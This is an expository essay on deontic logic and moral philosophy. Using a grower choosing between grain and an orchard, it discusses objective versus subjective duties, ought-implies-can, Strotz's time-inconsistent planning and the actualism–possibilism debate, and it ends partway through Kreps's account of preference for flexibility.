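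If the radical command remains in force and the grower plants an orchard anyway, the best remaining history is the one in which the grower tends it. The ranking still gives guidance after the breach because it has four grades and the command did not change the order of the orchard histories. A command that gave grain the value 1 and orchards the value 0 would have given no guidance on whether to tend the trees.

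### Repealing a rule

Van Benthem and Liu also derive rankings from ordered lists of criteria, like the priority sequences of Grossi and Turrini's players. They apply these lists to a standard puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations, James Forrester's gentle murder. The law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but also says that if Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. Two criteria in order of importance express this:

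1. Smith does not murder Jones.
2. Smith does not murder Jones, or does so gently.

No murder is best, a gentle murder is worse, and a violent murder is worst. If Smith is going to murder Jones, the remaining possibilities are equal by the first criterion, but the second still ranks a gentle murder above a violent one. With only the first criterion, there would be two grades, and a murderer would have no further duties, just as a grower who breaks the duty in set A has none.

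A lawmaker can reach this ranking by starting with a ban on murder and then commanding that any murder be gentle, which splits the lower grade in two, or by enacting both criteria as a new code. Van Benthem and Liu show that both methods give the same result, so for many purposes it does not matter whether a model changes the ranking or the criteria behind it.

The order of a code's criteria matters when a lawmaker repeals one of them. Suppose a second code contains the same two criteria as the first in the opposite order. It first separates violent murder from everything else and then separates gentle murder from no murder, so it produces the same three grades as the first code. If each lawmaker repeals the most important criterion, a gentle murder becomes as good as no murder under the first code. Under the second, murder is still wrong, but it no longer matters how Smith does it. The two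 codes imposed identical duties before the repeal but impose different ones after it, so a ranking or a set of numbers is not enough to predict the effect of a repeal.

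## Is an agent obliged to do what is best in fact or best as far as it can tell?

A grower who counts only two years of payments seems to have a duty to plant grain, although an orchard would earn more. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such duties are real. Objectivists hold that agents ought to do what is best given the facts, whether or not they know them, while subjectivists hold that agents ought to do what is best given what they know or believe. Others think "ought" has both senses. On this view, an agent can have two conflicting duties at once, and it remains open which should guide its choice.

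### A doctor with three drugs

The best-known case comes from Frank Jackson's article *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). A doctor, Jill, is treating a man for an unpleasant but not dangerous skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which. The values in the table are illustrative.

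| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Give B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Give C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

If B is the cure, then by the objective standard Jill ought to give B, and giving A is wrong. Yet almost everyone thinks she ought to give A. Jackson concluded that what an agent ought to do depends on expected value, calculated with the agent's own probabilities.

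The case is especially awkward for objectivists because Jill, though she doesn't know which drug is best, knows that it is B or C and not A. To maximize her chance of doing what she objectively ought to do, she would have to pick B or C and accept an even chance of killing her patient.

Objectivists usually reply that Jill acts wrongly but without blame if she gives A. In their view, a moral theory explains what makes actions right, and agents need some other method for deciding what to do. They therefore concede that the objective ought should not guide Jill's choice, but it can still guide advice. A colleague who has seen the laboratory report would tell Jill that she ought to give B, and a subjectivist has to explain why the colleague is not mistaken. Subjectivists usually answer that the advice gives Jill new information, which changes her duty.

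Howard-Snyder (2005), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, discusses a driver, Agnes, whose brakes fail. Agnes can go straight into a busy intersection or swerve into a field that looks empty. In fact, going straight would harm nobody and swerving would kill someone, but she cannot know this. Howard-Snyder finds it more plausible that Agnes ought to swerve. Agnes's case is easier for an objectivist than Jill's, because Agnes can at least swerve believing that it is best in fact.

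### Can a novice beat a chess champion?

Objective consequentialism is the theory that an agent ought always to take the available action whose actual consequences are at least as good as those of any other. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argued that the theory breaks the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. Objective consequentialism requires agents to produce the best consequences in every situation.
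2. In some situations, an agent cannot produce the best consequences.
3. An agent ought to do something only if it can do it.
4. So in some situations the agent has no duty to produce the best consequences, and objective consequentialism is false.

The second step seems paradoxical, since some available action must lead to the best consequences. Howard-Snyder defends it with an analogy to chess. A novice can make any of many series of moves, at least one of which would beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, but it does not follow that the novice can beat Karpov. Working out which series of choices would have the best consequences in ordinary life is even harder.

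Andrić (2016) traces this to a condition on ability: an agent can do something only if trying to do it would make success very likely. Howard-Snyder accepts the condition because duties make agents responsible, and responsibility makes sense only for what is up to the agent. J. L. Austin's golfer may be a counterexample. He sinks a difficult putt, so in ordinary English he had the ability to sink it, even if many other attempts would have missed. But the novice tries and loses, so Austin's example does not show that the novice could have won.

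Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubted the second step. Suppose that producing the best consequences is like opening a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. Someone who does not know the combination can still dial those ten digits, and would open the safe by doing so. Carlson pointed out that we can say this person is able to open the safe without giving up the link between ability and trying. We can hold that an agent can do something only if there is some way of doing it that the agent would succeed in carrying out if it tried, and the person at the safe meets this condition.

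The safe is a better test than the chess game because ignorance is the only obstacle to opening it. In the chess game, Karpov chooses his replies, so no opening move guarantees a win, and nobody knows whether White can force one. In a stit model, the novice therefore cannot see to it that Karpov loses, even if the novice understands chess perfectly.

Howard-Snyder accepts that the novice can win in some sense of "can", but not in the sense that matters for duty. Andrić supports this with an example from Eric Wiland. Anyone who can type can type the words of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. If that made them able to write the article in the sense that matters for duty, common-sense morality would surely require them to write it. It doesn't, so they are not able to write it in that sense. The example is persuasive only if the common-sense duty is objective. Someone who thinks "ought"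 has two senses can reply that common sense concerns only subjective duties, and that people have no subjective duty to write the article because they don't know what to type.

Carlson also objected to the first step. The theory may require the act that has the best consequences without requiring the agent to perform an act of the type "producing the best consequences". The person at the safe then ought to dial 448-961-5237, which is easy. Howard-Snyder answered that this turns the theory into a huge list of unrelated duties, such as playing a pawn to e4, checking one's email or taking two steps to the left.

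Andrić thinks Carlson can accept the list. The general formula, that an act is obligatory if and only if its consequences are better than those of any alternative, explains why each act is on the list, but it is not itself an instruction that anyone has to follow. This defence implies that agents sometimes cannot do what they ought to do under that description, even though they can perform the act. But Andrić thinks objectivists can accept this. The same defence would work for other theories. For example, a theory of rights can forbid someone to open a door that will hit a person on the other side, even if the one who opens it has every reason to think nobody is there.

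Qizilbash (1999), in a comment on Howard-Snyder's article, agreed that Howard-Snyder had paid too little attention to the option of limiting objective consequentialism to actions that agents can perform, but held that other arguments from "ought implies can" still discredit the theory. In *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), Howard-Snyder tried to rebut objections that depend on distinguishing senses of "can" and "ought". Andrić's defence seems to save objective consequentialism from contradiction, but it does not help Jill, who can give B but has no reason to pick it over C.

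### Consequences too distant to foresee

The problem is worse if nobody can foresee most of an action's consequences. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) describes a bandit who raids a German village around 100 BC and spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. By the objective standard, sparing her may have been a terrible mistake, but nobody could have known it then. Nobody can know it now either, because killing her might have led to something worse.

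Many actions affect who will be born. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves points out that this is true even of helping someone across a road. The delay to traffic can change when couples conceive, so different children are born, who later have different children of their own.

How often the objective and subjective oughts differ depends on whether these unseen effects cancel out. J. J. C. Smart hoped that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond. If so, the foreseeable effects determine which action is best, and the two oughts rarely differ. Lenman's example suggests that some effects grow instead. The actual totals may then differ enormously, in a direction unrelated to what the agent foresaw.

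Unseen effects can cancel in expectation. Suppose one option has a foreseeable advantage of 1, and the unseen difference between the options is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The first option then has only a 50.4 per cent chance of being better in fact, so the agent has almost no idea which option it objectively ought to choose. But the first option's expected advantage is still 1, so a subjectivist who goes by expected value would say the agent ought to choose it.

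Lenman doubts that agents are entitled to treat unknown effects as equally likely to be good or bad. He thinks that even if they are, the foreseeable effects provide only a very weak reason, like a general's reason to choose a D-Day landing site that would spare a dog a broken leg. But large unknown stakes don't make the known difference smaller. An expected advantage of 1 is worth as much when the unknown effects have a standard deviation of 100 as when they have none, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks.

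Greaves defends equal treatment when the evidence is symmetrical. For every way that helping someone across the road might lead to disaster, there is an equally likely way that not helping might. In other cases, the agent has reasons to expect lasting effects in each direction but no good way to weigh them. Paying for mosquito nets, for example, saves children's lives but probably also affects population growth, which could be good or bad for later generations. If the foreseeable benefit is again 1 and reasonable estimates of the later effects range from −10 to +10, the total advantage is between −9 and 11. An agent that accepts only what all the estimates agree on has no duty either way, just as overlapping values leave no duty under Horty's dominance test.

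The same distinction applies to edge values. An agent that assigns zero to every position at its horizon assumes that whatever lies beyond is equally good for all its options. This is reasonable for the person at the roadside but a mistake for a grower who knows that orchards yield later than grain.

### Horty's puzzles about knowledge

Horty devised three puzzles in which simply adding the usual treatment of knowledge to the dominance ought gives the wrong results. In that treatment, an agent knows A if A is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one, where a situation is a moment on a particular history.

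Someone places a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it from the agent. The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and an incorrect one pays nothing. The three versions of this puzzle differ only in the payment for refraining, which is €5, €10 or nothing.

If refraining pays €5, betting on whichever side is up is in fact best. The agent therefore has an objective duty to gamble, and it knows this because the duty holds whichever way the coin landed. Jill is in the same position, since she knows that she objectively ought to give one of the risky drugs. If refraining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win but does not know how.

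If refraining pays €10, the agent should obviously refrain, but the dominance ought does not require it to do so.

| | Heads up | Tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Refrain | 10 | 10 |

If the coin is heads up, the agent is at the moment described by the first column, where betting on heads and refraining are both worth 10. Both are optimal, so the agent has no duty to refrain. If the coin is tails up, betting on tails and refraining are both optimal, so again the agent has no duty to refrain. Applying the dominance ought never involves comparing the two columns.

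*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) added types of action to stit models. Betting on heads when the coin is heads up and betting on heads when it is tails up are different choice cells, because they belong to different moments, but they are the same type of action. An agent knowingly secures A if the type of action it performs guarantees A at every moment the agent cannot rule out. Horty later used types to define duties that depend on what the agent knows.

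*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) instead solved the puzzles with a second ordering of options. In Horty's models, an agent that cannot tell two moments apart cannot tell any of their histories apart either, so it does not know which bet it is making. In Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's models, the agent knows which bet it is making but not which side of the coin is up. It cannot tell betting on heads when the coin is heads up from betting on heads when it is tails up, but it can tell either of these from betting on tails.

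Their comparison works as follows. Take an option K and a moment m that the agent cannot rule out. Let K(m) be the histories at m that the agent cannot tell apart from those in K. Then

K′ is subjectively at least as good as K if K(m) ≤ K′(m) at every such moment m,

where ≤ compares sets of histories as before. K′ is subjectively better if the reverse does not hold. An agent subjectively ought to see to it that A if every option that no other option beats in this sense guarantees A at every moment the agent cannot rule out.

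In the puzzle, refraining yields 10 whether the coin is heads up or tails up. Betting on heads yields 10 if the coin is heads up but 0 if it is tails up, so refraining is subjectively better. Refraining is also subjectively better than betting on tails, by the same reasoning with heads and tails swapped. Because refraining is better than either bet, the agent subjectively ought to refrain.

The next table gives the duties in all three puzzles.

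| Refraining pays | Objective duty | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Bet on the side that is up | None |
| €10 | None | Refrain |
| Nothing | Bet on the side that is up | Bet on one side or the other |

The last entry differs slightly from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2019 account, which counts refraining among the subjectively best options even when it pays nothing. Refraining does not meet their own definition of subjectively best, because betting on heads never pays less and sometimes pays more. Their main conclusion, that the agent has no subjective duty to win, still holds because neither bet is sure to win.

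Their 2019 logic also has a complete set of axioms. An agent always knows its subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them, which may not be true of its objective duties. Neither kind of duty implies the other, but they cannot directly conflict if both use the same values. A subjectively better option is at least as good whichever side of the coin is up, so the agent can never be objectively obliged to avoid all its subjectively best options.

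The subjective ought therefore does not capture the philosophers' dispute, which is about conflicts. It also gives Jill no duty to choose the safe drug, because neither drug is better in both possible situations. Drug A is worth {8, 8} and drug B is worth {10, −100}.

### Duties based on beliefs

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, added a third ought that uses probabilities. Their example comes from the film *The Verdict* (1982). A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the last eight hours. The patient had a full meal an hour before arriving, but the chart is wrong about this. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies.

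| | Empty stomach | Full stomach | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the probability-weighted average, assuming the anaesthetist is 90 per cent sure the patient's stomach is empty. She has a belief-based duty to secure A if every option with the highest expected value guarantees A.

The three oughts differ in this case. Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has eaten. Subjectively, she has no duty, because neither option is better in both situations. Given her beliefs, she ought to give the anaesthetic. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that this last duty and her ignorance of the meal are together a good reason to excuse her. Under the belief-based ought, Jill also has the expected duty, to choose drug A, since it is worth 8 on average and the others −45.

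These duties depend heavily on the sizes of the values. In the example, killing the patient is only as bad as preparing the patient for surgery is good. If the death had a value of −100, the anaesthetist would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the patient's stomach was empty before she ought to give the anaesthetic. A modeller who uses expected values must therefore choose the numbers carefully, whereas Horty's dominance test uses only their order.

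A belief-based duty can even conflict with a subjective one. Suppose giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the stomach is empty, and both are worth 0 if it is full. Giving is then subjectively better. But the logic calculates each option's expected value from what the agent would believe while taking that option. If the anaesthetist would assign an empty stomach a probability of 0.1 while giving the anaesthetic and 0.9 while withholding it, giving is worth 0.2 and withholding 0.9. Her belief-based duty is therefore to withhold, even though her choice does not affect what the patient ate. Many decision theorists would take this as a reason to use the same probabilities for both options.

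### Which "can" each side needs

The logics let us state what Howard-Snyder and Carlson disagree about. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) collects ten versions of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature. In the table, OᵢA means that it ought to be the case for agent i that A. In the weaker of the paper's logics, this does not imply that the agent ought to bring A about. As before, ◇ means "on some history through the moment" and [i] means "agent i sees to it that".

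| Version | What OᵢA implies |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | not Oᵢ(not A) |
| Actual possibility | ◇A |
| Ability | ◇[i]A |
| Violability | ◇(not A) |
| Refrainability | ◇[i](not [i]A) |
| Opportunity | ◇A and ◇(not A) |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i]A and ◇(not A) |
| Control | ◇[i]A and ◇[i](not A) |
| Normatively can | Oᵢ◇A |
| Normatively able | Oᵢ◇[i]A |

Some versions imply others. For example, anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the logical and actual possibility versions, but need not accept that an agent can always violate its duties. Horty's theory includes the ability version.

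Now let A be "the safe is open". The agent can open the safe by dialling the right digits and can keep it shut by dialling others or none. A duty to open it therefore passes all ten tests, including control, which van Berkel and Lyon consider perhaps too strong. Carlson needs only the ability version. Howard-Snyder needs a principle that is not in the table:

OᵢA → ◇Kᵢ[i]A,

where Kᵢ means "agent i knows that". It requires an option with which the agent would knowingly open the safe, and there is none. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's subjective ought obeys this principle and their objective ought does not. Van Berkel and Lyon mention that philosophers sometimes use "ability" to include know-how, but they define it as having a choice that guarantees the result.

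The novice could beat Karpov, but no single move secures the win, so a duty to win would already violate the ability version of "ought implies can". An objectivist can accept this and require only the best move available. The two sides do disagree about the safe, but "ought implies can" does not settle that disagreement, because each side can consistently choose the version of the principle that suits its own sense of "ought".

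### Unknown facts and unfinished calculations

Jill lacks a fact about the drugs, while the chess novice has all the facts but cannot work out where the moves lead. Howard-Snyder's argument treats these two kinds of ignorance alike, but the logics treat them differently.

Suppose a note beside the safe gives the combination as the last ten digits of 3 to the power of 1,000. A patient person could work this out by hand in an afternoon, but the agent has one minute. The logics of Horty and of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assume that agents know everything that is true in all possible situations, including all of arithmetic, so they imply that the agent knows the combination and subjectively ought to dial it. The belief-based ought has the same problem, because it gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. These logics can represent an agent who doesn't know how a hidden coin landed,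 but not one who lacks the time to finish a calculation.

But the two kinds of ignorance should make no difference to what the agent ought to do at the moment of choice. Suppose the agent bets on whether the tenth digit from the end of that number is odd or even, instead of on a coin. If it has to answer at once and refraining pays as much as a correct bet, it ought to refrain, as with the coin. Hammond's estimates for truncated decision trees fit this view.

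Before that moment, the two cases can differ. An agent with an afternoon to spare can work out the answer by thinking, but no amount of thought will reveal how a hidden coin lies. An agent that guesses the answer without using the afternoon is therefore harder to excuse than one that guesses how the coin lies. Van Benthem and Liu's demand for careful deliberation but not omniscience applies here.

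The agent also has to judge whether the effort is worthwhile. If refraining pays €5 and a correct bet pays €10, a sure way of finding the answer is worth up to €5, whether the agent calculates it or looks under the cover. The agent can work this out because it can list the possible answers and their payments. It often has no such list when consequences are unforeseen. For example, a grower who has never considered the third year cannot work out what considering it would be worth.

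A subjectivist should therefore ask more of the grower than the best choice within the grower's current horizon. If extending the decision tree to a third year would take longer than the planting season allows, the grower does nothing wrong by planting grain. But if it would take ten minutes, and the grower has some reason to think that orchards do better in the long run, the grower's first duty is to look further ahead.

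## How should a choice be judged when later choices and preferences are uncertain?

A grower who considers all three years will plant the orchard, because tending it brings 11 and the best grain history brings 9. But planting settles only the first year. The grower has to choose again next spring and may not look as far ahead by then, perhaps because illness or a second farm leaves less time to plan. A grower who then looks only one year ahead will clear the orchard and end with 2, which is worse than either grain history.

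At planting time, then, the orchard has no settled value. It is worth 11 if the grower will still see the fruit coming next spring and 2 if not. If p is the probability of still seeing it, the orchard is worth on average

11p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 9p,

which exceeds 9 only if p is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Grain carries no such risk, because the grower will repeat the crop whether they see one year ahead or two.

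### Plans that change as the horizon moves

A planner may abandon a plan even if the planning horizon never shrinks. Suppose a grower has 12 sacks of grain to live on for four years, with no new harvest, and plans two years at a time. Each extra sack eaten in a year matters less than the one before, so the best plan divides the store equally between the two years being planned.

| Year | Sacks in store | Plan for the years in view | Sacks eaten |
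|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6, 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first year, the grower plans to eat six sacks in the second. In the second year, the third is also in view, and the grower eats only three. An even division would have allowed three sacks every year. The plan changes because the grower gave the third year no weight at first and gives it full weight a year later. The grower does not discount any of the years in view, give in to temptation or learn anything surprising about the store.

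The economist Robert Strotz worked out in general when plans reverse themselves. The agents in Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, see the whole future, but give less weight to what is further away. In a version with separate periods, an agent at date τ chooses a plan that maximizes

the sum over all dates t of λ(t − τ)·u(Cₜ),

where Cₜ is consumption at date t, u(Cₜ) is the satisfaction it brings, and λ(t − τ) is the weight the agent gives to satisfaction t − τ periods away. Strotz proved that an agent who keeps reconsidering will always confirm the original plan if and only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting at a constant rate. The relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957.

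Suppose instead that satisfaction one year away has a weight of 0.5 and satisfaction two years away a weight of 0.4. In 1956, the agent values 10 units of satisfaction in 1957 at 5 and 15 units in 1958 at 6, and so prefers to wait for the 15. In 1957, the same agent values the 10 units at 10 and the 15 units at 7.5, and so prefers the 10. With a constant discount factor of 0.8 a year, the agent prefers to wait in both years, because the values are 8 and 9.6 in 1956 and 10 and 12 in 1957.

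The grower with the sacks gives the current year and the next a weight of 1 and all later years a weight of 0. These weights do not fall at a constant rate, so Strotz's condition fails. It fails here because the grower has not yet thought about the third year, whereas Strotz's agent knows about 1958 and cares less about it.

### Three ways to plan for a change of mind

Strotz described an agent who never notices that their later choices conflict with their earlier plans. He called this agent a spendthrift, and later economists use the term naive. The agent adopts the plan that looks best today and is free to abandon it tomorrow. An agent who does notice the conflict can respond in two ways. In consistent planning, now usually called sophisticated planning, the agent chooses the best plan among those they will actually carry out. In precommitment, the agent removes later options or attaches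 a penalty to them.

The table shows what each planner does if the grower sees three years now and will see only one next spring.

| Planner | Choice now | Next spring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Orchard | Clears it | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Grain | Repeats it | 9 |
| Precommitting | Orchard, with a binding contract to tend it | Tends it | 11, less the cost of the contract |

The contract is worth buying if it costs less than 2. Strotz thought people often pay such prices. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest.

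Strotz prefers precommitment when the agent is certain about the future, but it can be disastrous for a short-sighted agent. If the grower with the sacks had made the first plan binding, they would have eaten six sacks in each of the first two years and had nothing for the last two. Replanning saves this grower from starving. Whether a commitment helps or harms an agent depends on whether the agent sees better now or will see better later.

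Strotz's agents face a further difficulty because their earlier and later selves give different weights to the same years, and neither is mistaken. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", so asking what the person really wants is like asking what a group of people who disagree wants. He tentatively suggested letting people bind themselves only from a couple of years ahead, when no immediate pleasure can sway them. The orchard grower's problem is easier because both selves want as much money as possible, and the later one would agree with the earlier one if somebody pointed out the fruit.

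### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have also debated whether to judge an act by the best plan or by the plan the agent will follow. Their standard example comes from work by Holly Smith in the 1970s. In *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, Chung (2019) describes the version in Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 article *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because nobody would review the book. If he declined, someone less suitable would review it.

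The grower's three main outcomes have the same order: planting and tending the orchard (11), planting grain (9), and planting and clearing the orchard (2). Philosophers have given three main answers to the question of what someone in this position ought to do:

- **Possibilism:** an agent ought to perform an act if it is part of the best series of acts that the agent can perform over the rest of its life. Procrastinate ought to accept.
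- **Actualism:** an agent ought to perform an act if what would happen if it did so is better than what would happen if it did anything else. Procrastinate ought to decline.
- **Securitism:** an agent ought to perform an act if it is part of the best course of action that the agent can now make sure of. What Procrastinate ought to do depends on whether a resolution made today would last.

All three sides can agree that Procrastinate is able to accept and write. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they disagree about which of the things an agent can do are relevant options.

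#### Possibilism

Possibilists argue that people should not escape a duty by being disposed to neglect it. Procrastinate can write the review, and his laziness seems a poor reason to excuse him. They can also keep the principle that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on the duty it implies can lead to the worst outcome. Under possibilism, Procrastinate ought to accept, but if he does, nobody will review the book. He has this duty however terrible the result would be. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional duty to decline if he will not write the review. This resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, except that he has not yet done anything wrong. His saying that he won't write the review does not make the duty to decline unconditional, because he still could write it.

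A friend who knows Procrastinate well would surely advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepted this but denied that the advice is true. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell the child to turn left, although that advice is false. This reply explains how good advice can be false, but it gives Procrastinate little help if he is advising himself.

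#### Actualism

Actualists judge a choice by what the agent would actually do later. Their view gives the natural answer when only the agent's own interests are at stake, as in Christopher Woodard's example of Smith, who is afraid of flying. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought a ticket, she would stay at home. It is hard to believe that she ought to waste the money. The grower's choice is also about self-interest, so examples like Smith's bear on it more directly than Procrastinate's does.

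The objection is that actualism can recommend terrible acts that the agent could easily avoid. If a murderer will choose to kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

Jackson and Pargetter softened the view by making the answer depend on which options are compared. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if they are whole courses of action. He cannot do both, but he can still avoid breaking any duty. As Jackson and Pargetter explain in a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), he ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would not hold, so he would have had no duty to decline. Their view requires them to give up the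 principle that someone who ought to do A and B ought to do A.

Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, adapts an example to show that an actualist who compares an act only with not doing it can reach a terrible conclusion. Alice is about to give a rival a glass of arsenic. If she did not give the rival drain cleaner, she would give her the arsenic, which is worse. On this view, Alice therefore ought to give her drain cleaner, even though she could just as easily give her water. Comparing all the drinks at once avoids this result but does not resolve the murderer's case.

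#### Securitism

Portmore's argument begins with a doctor, Singh, who can inject one drug with each hand. Giving both drugs would cure her patient, giving only one would kill him, and giving neither would leave him in pain for life. Singh intends to kill him by giving only drug A. If we treat it as settled that she will not give drug B, we must conclude that she should withhold drug A too. But she controls both hands equally, so she should give both drugs. Portmore concludes that we should not treat as settled anything the agent now controls as fully as the act being judged.

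On this view, Procrastinate's future laziness counts only if he can do nothing about it today. If he would write the review after firmly resolving to do so, he ought to make that resolution and accept. If no resolution would last, he has to treat his later behaviour as a given, as he would another person's.

Portmore's earlier definition also requires that the agent be able to secure the result with attitudes that it has good enough reason to hold. If Portmore could ensure a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depended on it, he would have no duty at two in the afternoon to eat one at six. Likewise, if the grower could be sure of tending the trees only by coming to believe that clearing them brings bad luck, tending them would not count as something the grower can secure.

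Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, objects that securitism asks much more of virtuous people than of vicious ones. If two professors receive the same invitation, the one whose resolutions last has to write a review, while the one whose resolutions never last only has to decline. Jacob Ross used the case of Sally, a good person whom others will corrupt through no fault of hers, to raise another problem. The best she can secure now is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, although when the time comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitism implies that, as of now, she ought to kill one person at that later time, but that when the time comes she ought not to.

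Securitists can reply that Sally can do nothing now to secure the better outcome. That seems right as guidance for today, but it is a strange account of what she is morally required to do in five years. This is less of a problem for the grower, who only needs to know what to plant.

#### The grower's three answers

For the grower, the answers depend on what a resolution to tend the trees would achieve.

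| Situation | Possibilism | Actualism | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grower would resolve to tend, and the resolution would last | Orchard | Orchard | Orchard |
| A resolution would last, but the grower would not make one | Orchard | Grain | Orchard |
| No resolution would last | Orchard | Grain | Grain |

In the last row, a possibilist grower who does today's duty ends with 2. Michael McKinsey proposed ranking an agent's duties, which gives some support to both answers. The grower's primary duty would be to plant and tend the orchard, and a grower who is not going to do that has a secondary duty to plant grain. A grower who does neither violates both duties. The secondary duty is the useful guide for planting because it takes account of what will happen next spring.

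Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, defend another mixed view, hybridism, and argue that it avoids a defect shared by actualism and securitism. In the example they use, Alice is invited to a wedding. She gets 20 if she goes and stays sober, 15 if she stays at home to work, and −20 if she goes and gets drunk. If she accepted, she would get drunk. Accepting could therefore leave her 5 better off than staying at home, but would actually leave her 35 worse off.

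### Short sight is not a refusal

Procrastinate will know next month that he should write the review, and will freely choose not to. But the grower clears the orchard because clearing looks best when only one year is considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent can fail to follow through because of ignorance, clumsiness or an inability to grasp a future act, as well as bad character. The three definitions therefore apply to the grower too, but the arguments for and against them are different in the grower's case.

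The objection that actualism excuses people too easily is much weaker here, because a grower who plants grain because they expect to stop looking far enough ahead to consider the fruit is not using a vice as an excuse. If they planted the orchard and later cleared it, they would break an objective duty to tend the trees while doing what they subjectively ought to do. Blame would be fair only if they could easily have looked further ahead next spring and did not bother.

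The remedies differ too. Telling Procrastinate that he ought to write the review gives him no new information. The grower may need only a note on the barn door saying that the trees will bring 12 in the third year. If the grower would read and believe it, actualists and securitists can both recommend planting the orchard and leaving the note. A note is also safer than a contract, since the grower can still clear the trees if something goes wrong.

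What the grower knows at planting time also matters. Someone with no reason to expect their foresight to shrink ought subjectively to plant the orchard, although by the actualist's objective standard they ought to plant grain. Strotz's naive planner may be reasonable the first time, but a grower who has cleared several orchards they meant to tend has evidence about their future self and should use it.

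### Judging whole plans

Under Horty's dominance ought, the grower has no duty at the start, because the grower might later clear the trees. *Strategic Oughts*, the final chapter of *Agency and Deontic Logic* (Horty 2001), extends the theory from single choices to strategies, which are functions that assign to each moment one of the actions available there. The chapter defines a dominance ordering for strategies and uses the resulting ought to analyse the dispute between actualists and possibilists.

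The grower has two options at each of three moments of choice, which gives eight strategies. These lead to only four histories, because each strategy also specifies a choice at a moment the grower never reaches. Since there are no other agents or chance events, each strategy leads to a single value. That value is 11 if the grower plants and tends the orchard, and lower otherwise. If the ought ranges over full strategies, the grower therefore ought to plant and tend the orchard, which is the possibilist's answer.

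The result changes if we remove the strategies that the grower would not follow. If they will see only one year ahead next spring, the remaining strategies are to plant grain and repeat it, worth 9, or to plant the orchard and clear it, worth 2. The grower therefore ought to plant grain. Both the actualist and Strotz's consistent planner reach this answer. Removing strategies changes which plans are compared but not how histories are ranked. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter similarly treat how to evaluate options and how to select them as different questions.

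A logic that compares whole strategies favours some views over others. If all the best strategies guarantee both A and B, they all guarantee A, so the logic contains the principle that Jackson and Pargetter reject. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses the complaint that a logic should stay neutral in such disputes. Nair thinks that logic and ethics should be judged by the same evidence, and that neither automatically overrides the other. On that view, the principle counts in favour of possibilism, but the examples of the murderer and the unread book still count as evidence for the sides they support.

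### Keeping options open

So far the agent has either wanted the same things throughout or known how its weights would change. People often do not know what they will want. Strotz thought this uncertainty was why they do not precommit more often, since they will also pay to have more options later. The economist David Kreps gave the standard theory of that willingness to pay in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979).

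In Kreps's model, an agent chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Suppose there are two options, x and y, and two equally likely future tastes.

| | First taste | Second taste | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only x | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Only y | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Both x and y | 10 | 8 | 9 |

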